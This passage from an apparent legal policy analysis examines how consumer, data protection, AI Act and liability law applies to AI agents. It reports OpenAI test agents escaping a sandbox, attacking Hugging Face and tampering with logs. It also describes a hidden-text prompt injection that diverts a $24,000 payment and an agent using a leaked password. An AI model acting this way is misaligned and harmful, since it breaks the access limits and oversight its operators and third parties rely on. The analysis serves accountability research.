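A shop or hospital that ignores those frameworks still has to obey the law. Consumer protection, data protection and financial regulation govern what an organisation does to people, whether it acts through a clerk, a paper form or an AI agent. If these laws already cover most of what agents do, legislators may need to add very little.

### The same rules for an agent as for an employee

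In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, says a business is as responsible for its agent's behaviour as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

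One of the CMA's examples is an agent that handles refunds. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a customer who receives faulty goods usually has 30 days to reject them and get the money back. If a customer asks for a refund on a faulty kettle nine days after it arrived and the agent refuses, the shop has denied a legal right. The same is true if the agent promises the refund but never calls the refund tool. In this respect, consumer law already governs what agents do, including when they fail to act.

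If the agent instead refunds £400 for the £40 kettle, the customer has lost nothing, so consumer law doesn't help and the shop has to protect itself.

Other specialists reason in the same way. Hayley Fletcher, a senior director at the CMA, said in a discussion reported in Mondaq's *AI In Advertising* that it is largely irrelevant whether a person or an AI system generated a claim, because what matters is the claim's effect on consumers. In the United States, *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, by Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, argues that a company keeps all its legal duties when it delegates work to an agent. It recommends distinguishing what an agent can access from what it has authority to do, as employers do with staff. For example, a bookkeeper may be able to open every account in the system but have permission to pay only a few suppliers.

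Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that in financial regulation, too, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) treats the legal position as depending on what the agent does. If an assistant that explains a household's spending starts recommending loans or helping with applications, its provider might be carrying on credit broking, a regulated activity, and need authorisation. Adding a tool can therefore change a company's legal duties even if the model stays the same.

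This approach has real advantages. It applies today, and it doesn't depend on an agreed definition of "agent".

### How British regulators have used existing law

On 30 October the CMA, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for a consumer. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators welcome these agents but warn of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They want businesses to consider how a consumer gives an agent permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong, and how the consumer can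 put it right.

On 16 November the four regulators also wrote to ministers. The DRCF (2026) says the letter sets out what the regulators expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. According to Legal 500's summary, firms should approach regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and check later product changes against those requirements.

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in Britain eight days later. The CMA (2026) had discussed the launch with Meta for several weeks, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO.

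This is the best evidence that existing law can influence an agent before it harms anyone. But the change the CMA announced was to the contract, and its statement doesn't identify the terms that Meta rewrote. The CMA will review how Muse behaves in practice as the product spreads. It also urges consumers to check their agent's permissions and approval settings regularly. That is sensible, but testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that many people will not use such controls well.

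### Data protection law and an agent's permissions

Data protection is the British regime that comes closest to governing tool calls, because looking up, copying and emailing a record are all ways of processing personal data. On 8 October the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, including the reports of agents reaching Hugging Face. It is still enquiring about what risk assessments and safeguards were in place at the time.

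Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document with six themes. For each theme, the ICO explains the difficulty, states what it currently expects and asks for evidence. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) sets out the main expectations:

- An organisation should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, and back it with permissions and approval thresholds that suit the risk.
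- Each agent should have a registered owner, a purpose and a set of permissions.
- If an agent behaves unexpectedly, the organisation should be able to reconstruct what happened.

These resemble the voluntary frameworks, but here they are a regulator's reading of legal duties that already exist.

The ICO also takes a broad view of who counts as a "controller", the party with the main responsibility for personal data. Some developers have argued that they are controllers only for building, maintaining and securing a system, and that others are responsible for its later use. The ICO replies that whoever decides an agent's protocols, permissions and access controls may be helping to decide how it uses data, and so may share responsibility. The shop that lets its refund agent open every customer's record would clearly be a controller, and a developer whose default settings gave the agent that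 access might be one too.

UK law has special rules for significant decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. An agent may reach such a decision in several steps. Suppose a lender's agent collects an applicant's bank records, estimates their income, calculates a score and drafts a rejection, and an employee then clicks "send". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects the lender to assess the whole workflow. The employee's click would add little meaningful human involvement unless they understood the score and had the authority to change the outcome.

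A user's instruction does not justify everything the agent does next. Someone who gives an agent access to their inbox also exposes messages from people who have never used the agent, and the provider needs a lawful reason to process those people's data.

The call for evidence is not binding. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), an ICO executive director, acknowledges that agents raise novel questions about how the law applies and expects guidance in spring 2027. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow, and the ICO would take it into account in enforcement. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of an unsettled question. A controller must use data only for compatible purposes, but it may have no real control over what an agent collects along the way.

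The regulators are right that existing law applies to what agents do, but the ICO is still deciding several points about what deployers must do to comply.

### How the EU's AI Act classifies an agent

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents. It classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose and general-purpose models by their capability.

The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system is "high-risk" if that use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and access to essential public services, or if the system is a safety component of certain regulated products. A system that only does preparatory work for a listed use may not count as high-risk, unless it profiles people.

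Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the shop's payments agent would not be high-risk, whether its limit is £2,000 or £2 million. An agent that reschedules outpatient appointments is harder to classify. The list includes emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare, but doesn't mention scheduling.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The duties cover the models behind most leading agents, but they don't require anyone to examine the tools and permissions that a deployer adds.

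### Logging and human oversight under the Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, and both provider and deployer must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require an entry for every tool call. Someone reading the rule carelessly might think it allowed a log that included the agent's final recommendations but not the records it had opened, but such a log would make many failures impossible to trace.

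The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties address several of the weaknesses in human approval, but they concern whether a person *can* intervene. The Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action before it takes effect, so a fast agent could do damage before anyone pressed a working stop button.

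The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments agreed earlier that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A recruitment agent that goes into service today is therefore subject to the EU's data protection and employment law, but not yet to the Act's rules on logging and oversight.

### When a general-purpose agent gets a high-risk task

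Classification by purpose works well for software that does one job. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants knows it is selling a recruitment system. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because it can rank applicants one day and order printer paper the next.

Suppose a bakery subscribes to an office agent sold for email, scheduling and documents. The owner gives it 60 job applications and asks it to reject the weakest 50. Recruitment is on the list, and ranking the applicants almost certainly involves profiling them, so the exception for preparatory work would not apply.

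Under Article 25 of the Act, a business that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. On a strict reading, one prompt would make the bakery responsible for testing the system, writing technical documentation and completing a conformity assessment, which it couldn't realistically do. The original provider normally has to help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

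A more lenient reading is that a single instruction doesn't change a product's purpose and the bakery has only misused it. Then the provider has no high-risk duties, because it never intended the use, and it is unclear who does. The strict reading protects applicants better on paper, but it puts the burden on the bakery, which is least able to carry it. A provider that knows its customers often use the agent for recruitment should find it harder to rely on a line in its terms, particularly if its advertising suggests otherwise.

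Agents are also harder to classify because they choose some of their own steps. Suppose the owner only asks the agent to fill the December shifts. The agent reads old messages, infers which employees complain least and gives them the best hours. Allocating work based on people's behaviour or personal traits is also on the high-risk list, but neither the provider nor the owner intended it. The purpose became high-risk partway through the task, so a classification made before release could not have covered it.

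A tool limit would work better than classification here. If the agent has access only to employees' contracted hours and availability, it can't rank them by temperament. A provider could also have the agent stop and ask before it starts any task on the Act's list. The agent would have to recognise such a task, which is easier when it is given a folder of CVs than when it is given a shift rota.

The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's July test may have qualified when it began, because it was meant to stay in a sandbox. It may have lost the exemption once the agents were on Hugging Face's servers, because it was no longer confined to the sandbox.

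### Federal policy in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal statute. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review of the most capable models. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, agencies use a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days to examine the model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

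The order does not require developers to get a licence or to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if agencies define the covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short. Officials finalised the details in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the White House had not released them.

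Even a thorough review of a model before release may come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released. Such a review also can't show whether a shop has given its agent too much access.

The government has stronger powers than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted crime under existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* interprets this directive as covering autonomous systems that gain unauthorised access to data.

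Those criminal laws cover actions, but they generally also require that a person acted knowingly or with intent. They therefore fit someone who sends an agent to break into a company better than a developer whose agent does so unasked.

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a one-page White House accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to internal controls to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems. This addresses agents' actions more directly than the executive order does. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and sets no single testing method, so two companies could apply very different standards and both keep their promise.

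### What California and Colorado require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. This makes the law more relevant to the events of July than a review before release would be.

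The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers harmful conduct by a model, including a cyberattack that it carries out without meaningful human oversight and conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. But the incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, so an agent that emptied one shop's bank account would fall far below the threshold.

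Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so that attack would have to qualify in another way. For example, an incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring and in doing so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents did interfere with logs, but lawyers could dispute whether the attack met the other conditions of that test.

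California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions about people, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare when software fully or largely replaces human judgment. Businesses must notify people beforehand and often let them opt out. Human review exempts a decision from these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it and has authority to change the result.

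In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence consequential decisions, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. A person who receives an unfavourable decision can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review.

Rules like these might help the bakery's rejected applicants, depending on the size of the business and where it operates. They probably wouldn't help the stranger whom an agent removed from a gym's waiting list, because taking away someone's place in a class is hardly a consequential decision. Both states' rules on decisions also apply only to identifiable decisions about a person, and when an agent deletes a database, there may be no such decision to explain or review.

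### A duty of loyalty to the user

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate how an agent treats its own user. Warner published it on 29 June as a discussion draft, so it imposes no duties. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes it as the first federal draft law on the power of agents.

It would require online platforms with at least 50 million American customers to admit agents that users choose, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. A shopper could send an independent agent to buy things on Amazon. If the shopper used Amazon's own assistant, Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa served the shopper's interests. Agents would owe their users fiduciary duties, the kind of loyalty a lawyer owes a client. The Federal Trade Commission would oversee the system.

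A duty of loyalty would reach actions that other rules miss. Suppose an agent buys a £60 kettle from a seller that pays its developer a commission, although an identical one costs £40. The agent has produced no offensive text and leaked no personal data, and the user authorised a purchase, but the user has lost £20 that a loyal agent would have saved.

Goodman points out that the duty could work only if an agent can identify what its user wants and the user can see what the agent did. The draft also mainly protects the user. For example, an agent could serve its user loyally by removing a stranger from the waiting list.

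### What each duty attaches to

| Law or process | What the duty attaches to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law | What a business tells consumers, and how it treats them | In force |
| UK data protection law | Each use of personal data, and some decisions about people | In force; guidance on agents due in spring 2027 |
| AI Act: notice that people are dealing with AI | Text and other interaction | In force since August 2026 |
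| AI Act: high-risk systems | The system before release, then its supervision in use | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act: most capable models | The model, before and after release | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 | The model before release | Voluntary |
| California's frontier AI law | The developer's safety plan, and serious incidents | In force |
| California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions | A decision about a person | Start in January 2027 |
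| AI AGENT Act | The agent's conduct towards its user | Discussion draft |

Very little of this law is about text, so regulation in general is not built for chatbots. More often, the problem is whether a legal duty applies while an agent is acting. UK data protection law is the strongest candidate for such a duty, since it requires an organisation to have suitable security whenever its agent uses personal data. If the ICO's guidance confirms that this security includes permissions and approval thresholds, British deployers will have a legal reason to check many tool calls before they run.

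### The gaps that remain

That duty applies only to personal data, which an agent may not handle when it deletes a company's source code or pays £6,500 to the wrong business. Contract law will often settle such losses between the companies involved, but no regulator is responsible for requiring a check before the agent acts.

Where the law does apply, it may work too slowly. The CMA expects someone with suitable experience to review a refund agent's exchanges regularly. If an agent handles 200 requests a day and wrongly refuses 5% of them, a weekly review would find 70 customers who had already been denied refunds. The shop would have to repay them, but some might have already given up and bought a replacement.

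Responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved, according to DRCF research reported by Lewis Silkin. Suppose the customer's personal agent accepts store credit for the broken kettle because the shop's agent offered it first. The customer had a right to cash and never knowingly gave it up. The shop can say that it dealt with an authorised representative, and the developer of the customer's agent can say that the user switched on automatic acceptance. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* adds that one agent can trigger duties under several regimes at once, exposing gaps that sector-based regulation was not designed to address.

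For outsiders, the largest gap in existing law is in the duties to disclose incidents. UK data protection law generally requires an organisation to report a serious breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. That duty falls mainly on whoever was responsible for the data, and they can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed. If the Australian Medicare site had been a British one with the same contents, the duty probably wouldn't have applied at all, because the files the agent reached held aggregate statistics. Even if the developer had known for a month that its agent had entered someone else's system, none of the disclosure duties described here would clearly have required it to tell the owner.

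## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

A victim who finds out whose agent did the damage still has to establish who should pay. Suppose a chain of cafés in California builds a purchasing agent on another company's model. The office manager asks the agent to buy 40 coffee grinders from a regular supplier. The agent places the order, then opens the supplier's website to see how to pay. A fraudster has broken into the site and hidden a message, in white text on a white background, telling AI systems that the supplier has changed banks. The agent sends $24,000 to the fraudster's account. A week later the grinders arrive with an unpaid invoice for $24,000.

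### What each party could have done

The fraudster committed a crime, but the police may never find them. The cafés will bear the loss unless they can recover the money from somebody else.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | That models sometimes obey planted text | Training, testing and warnings | Made the model more resistant and told customers how often it still fails |
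| Deployer (the café chain) | The supplier's real account number | The agent's tools and limits | Compared the account with its own records |
| User (the office manager) | What to buy and from whom | The request and any approval | Checked the account, if the agent had asked |
| Tool provider (the payment service) | That the chain had never paid this account | How quickly the money left | Delayed a first payment to a new account |
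| Supplier | Perhaps nothing | Its website | Kept the intruder out |
| Fraudster | That the bank details were false | The hidden text | Obeyed the law |

The chain could have prevented the payment most easily, but several other parties could have stopped it too. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, to trace responsibility through five layers of human choice: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and care after release. Here the clearest fault is in deployment, because the chain let its agent pay any account. The layers help identify who made which choice, but they don't show how to divide responsibility for the $24,000 among those parties.

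In California, none of these parties can blame the agent itself. Legal scholar Anita Srinivasan (2026) explains that since January, the state law AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still argue that somebody else was at fault.

### Negligence and the cost of care

A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury, as Keith reports in *Panel* (2026). In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of a reasonable precaution as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

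*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose the café chain has a 2% chance each year of losing $24,000 to planted text, an expected loss of $480 a year. A check on account numbers would prevent nearly all of that loss for $200 a year, so the chain should pay for it. If the chain skipped the check and later sued the developer, a court would probably reduce any award for that reason.

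Now suppose the developer has 10,000 customers with the same exposure. Their expected losses total $4.8 million a year. Extra training that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would save $2.4 million, so it is worth doing. But if every customer had a check that stopped 90% of the bad payments, only $480,000 of expected losses would remain, and the training would save $240,000, less than it costs.

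These figures are invented, but they show why developers and deployers can each blame the other. What counts as reasonable care for one depends on what the other does. *Position*, a 2024 paper on liability for agents, therefore treats "Who is best able to prevent harms?" as a central question for the courts.

The developer's best defence is that nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to planted text. That defence would be stronger for a recent model, because newer models resist planted text much better than older ones.

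The café chain also faces an obstacle unrelated to AI. Many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between businesses that could have divided the risk in a contract. A barista injured by a badly chosen grinder would have an easier claim than the company that lost $24,000.

### Is a model a product?

Product liability lets people sue a manufacturer over a defective product or an inadequate warning, even if they have no contract with it. Courts have not settled whether it applies to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go forward. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes the ruling as part of a trend towards treating AI systems as products.

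When one item leaves the factory with a fault that the others don't have, product liability is strict, meaning that the manufacturer pays even if it was careful. But every copy of a model is the same, so the café chain would have to argue that the design was defective or the warning inadequate. For design defects, many states require the claimant to show that a safer design was practicable, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care. The developer could also answer that it sold only a component, and that the chain built the part that released the money.

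The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The U.S. Senate text of the bill has separate sections on developers and deployers, and both sections cover harm to businesses as well as consumers.

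The senators presented the bill as a response to chatbots that had harmed children, and Hawley compared it to the law on defective toy cars. Its approach would also suit agents, because a defect in a system can lead to a bad payment as easily as to bad advice. Under the bill, the café chain could spend less time arguing about whether a model is a product, but it would still have to argue about whether a model that occasionally obeys planted text is defective.

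### What an agent can commit a company to

Lawyers have long used the word "agent" for a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* expects courts to adapt this body of law to AI, and describes three ways in which a principal can become responsible:

- *Actual authority* comes from what the principal has told or allowed the agent to do, which could include permission settings.
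- *Apparent authority* exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act.
- *Ratification* happens when the principal knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act. If the purchasing agent had ordered 60 grinders and the cafés had kept them all, they would probably have to pay for 60.

The chain gave its agent actual authority to order from this supplier, so it owes the supplier $24,000 regardless of what happened to the first payment. Dickinson Wright reaches the same result from a different argument. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as the user's instrument, not as a legal agent. An employer can sometimes escape responsibility by showing that an employee was pursuing their own business, but a company can't make that argument about a tool. Nearly every state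 also has a statute on electronic transactions that makes contracts binding when software forms them without anyone reviewing the deal.

Agency law is much less useful for recovering the money. A human buyer who paid a fraudster might lose their job, and one who did it deliberately would have broken a duty of loyalty to the employer. The risk of being fired or sued helps keep human agents careful and honest. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose, and its principal can't sue it.

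*Mobley v. Workday* suggests a way to hold the company behind the software liable. Job applicants sued Workday, which supplies AI screening tools to employers, for discrimination. A federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday itself was the employers' agent. If the cafés had hired another firm to handle all their purchasing, they might make a similar argument about that firm. The argument would be harder to make against a developer that only supplied a model.

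### Contracts that leave the customer responsible

The cafés and the developer have a contract, so its terms may decide the dispute before a court considers whether anyone was careless. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Other contracts limit how much the supplier has to pay. If the café chain's contract capped damages at a year's fees of $3,000, the chain could recover at most an eighth of its loss.

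Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that customers will look for ways around such caps. In its example, a company asks an agent to buy ten chairs at $100 each, but the agent gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, spending $100,000 instead of $1,000. The customer might argue that the provider was grossly negligent, because many contracts don't apply the cap to gross negligence. That argument would be difficult to make in the café case, where the developer can say that every model has the same weakness and that the chain skipped a basic check.

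There is a reasonable case for making the customer responsible, since only the customer knows what its agent can access. A developer that sells the same model to a poetry website and a bank can't predict how much either could lose. But a contract clause that makes the customer responsible for every mistake includes mistakes that only the developer could have prevented, and it removes much of the developer's financial reason to prevent them.

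A contract binds only the companies that signed it. If the agent had emptied a stranger's account, the stranger could still sue the developer, the chain or both. The clause would affect only how those two divide the cost, and a small café chain might not have the money to pay its share.

Two of the bills in Congress would restrict such terms. The AI LEAD Act has a part on "unconscionable" limits on liability. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that a contract can't waive the duties in the AI AGENT Act, including the duty to act as a prudent person would.

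### When nobody intended to break in

Criminal law fits the fraudster in the café case well because they meant to steal, but it fits poorly when no person meant to do wrong. Suppose the office manager asks the agent to find out what rival cafés pay for grinders, and the agent finds a leaked password, logs in to a rival's account and copies its invoices. The office manager wanted a price comparison, the chain didn't know about the password, and the developer had never heard of the rival.

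The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation. Victims who have lost at least $5,000 can also sue under it. According to California's complaint, as summarised in Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026), repairs occupied Hugging Face's whole security team for two weeks, so the company would easily pass that threshold. It would be harder to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the access.

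According to Dickinson Wright, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud law, arguing that the company can't avoid the consequences by blaming an AI.

Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a white paper by Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford. They point out that courts infer intent from behaviour and already attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional: how far it went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was operating.

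The agents that attacked Hugging Face would score highly on the first two. But treating the act as intentional doesn't establish which company or person should answer for it, and establishing that matters most when the penalty is prison. A fair criminal rule would also require a person to be at fault, for example by ignoring a warning.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that looks for that fault in the decision to run or build the agent. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes three main provisions:

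- *Operators* would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- *Developers* would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

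The operator rule therefore requires operators to know they are running the agent, but no longer to intend to enter a particular computer. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, which is an odd test to apply to software. Hawley's own account is clearer because it applies the test to users. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as writing that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". On that reading, the chain would probably not be liable for the leaked password unless it had reason to expect something similar.

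Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their models' hacking abilities, so they could hardly deny knowing about them. The dispute would be about their safeguards, which a prosecutor would have to show were unreasonable. "Had reason to know" and "reasonable" are terms from negligence law, and using them to send people to prison is a serious step. Murphy says that the heads of large AI companies should develop responsibly or face prison. Speakers on the panel that Keith describes warned against assuming criminal intent just because an agent broke the law, though they noted that some statutes already punish recklessness.

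The bill covers only hacking. In the original café case, the agent used its employer's account to pay the wrong person, so the bill wouldn't help the chain recover its $24,000.

### What California and Arizona are doing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has avoided the problem of intent by using other laws. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November the state sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

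In its suit, California alleges that OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tests its models and that its conduct is a public nuisance, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Neither claim depends on showing that OpenAI meant its agents to attack anyone. The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the disputed practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

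The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply helps OpenAI if the question is whether it behaved worse than its competitors, but it also suggests that the danger was well known. American courts don't accept common practice as proof of reasonable care.

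Arizona went further on 18 November, when its attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*, a Reuters story, notes that an investigation may not lead to charges. Mayes didn't name the other companies or the banks, and Infobae reports that the public still doesn't know what the agents did inside the banks or whether it affected any customers. The investigation is separate from Arizona's civil suit of 14 October, which concerns how ChatGPT's design affects the people who talk to it.

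Florida has also sued OpenAI and, personally, its chief executive, Sam Altman. Dickinson Wright reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

### Strict liability or reasonable care?

Legal scholars disagree about how much of this law needs to change. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that AI mostly fits traditional tort law, the law of civil wrongs. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he would make targeted refinements, because he thinks AI raises distinctive problems only in complex systems and in systems that benefit third parties. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*,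 Rossini (2026) finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

The café case supports parts of both views. Existing law quite easily settles what the chain owes its supplier. The developer's liability is far less certain, because the contract may exclude it, the loss is purely financial, and nobody has defined what makes a model defective.

Strict liability would remove some of that uncertainty. At the Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended it for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Victims wouldn't need to work out what a careful company would have done, which is hard when the evidence belongs to the company they are suing.

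Strict liability would also change how much risky work a developer takes on. Suppose a test is worth $600,000 to a developer but has an expected cost to strangers of $1 million, even with every reasonable safeguard. Under a rule based on reasonable care, the developer could run the test with those safeguards and owe nothing for any harm. Strict liability would make the developer pay the $1 million on average, so the developer would cancel the test.

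That is a good result only if the $600,000 includes everything the test is worth. A test that uncovers a dangerous ability may be worth another $2 million to the rest of the world, none of which goes to the developer. Strict liability would then stop a test that ought to happen. This is one reason to take Herbosch's concern about benefits to third parties seriously.

Hawley told the hearing that whoever makes a faulty product has to pay for the harm, and he endorses the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". That describes strict liability, but his bill on agents makes a company liable only if it was reckless or lacked reasonable safeguards. Under the bill, a careful company might not have to pay for harm its agent caused.

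A middle course is to vary the rule with the level of risk. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jonathan Zittrain, Jordi Weinstock and Joshua Joseph that borrows from medieval English law on animals. The proposal sorts AI systems by risk and by whether somebody can answer for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and the owner compensates people for its mistakes. A high-risk system under human control is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. A low-risk open model that thousands of people have copied and changed is like a fox, which nobody owns.

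The café chain's agent might be low-risk while it buys napkins and high-risk once it can spend $24,000, so its classification would have to depend on its permissions as well as its model.

### Developer or deployer?

Deployers choose an agent's permissions and can often prevent harm cheaply, which is a strong reason to make them responsible for ordinary losses. Only developers can change the model, and they know most about how often it fails. They can also spread the cost of failures over many customers. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

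In the most serious incident so far, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so there is no need to choose among them. OpenAI had no customer to share the blame, and Hugging Face had no contract with it about the test.

For ordinary products, victims shouldn't have to choose between suing the developer and suing the deployer before they know what happened. A court could let them sue both and leave the two companies to divide the damages, as courts often do when several defendants have caused one injury. This protects victims well, but a rich developer could end up paying for a careless deployer that has gone bankrupt.

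### Does the threat of paying change behaviour?

Liability can deter a company only to the extent that the company expects to pay. That expected payment is roughly

*p* × *q* × min(*L*, *W*),

where *p* is the chance of the harm, *q* is the chance that a victim traces it and wins compensation, *L* is the loss, and *W* is the most the company can pay, including its insurance.

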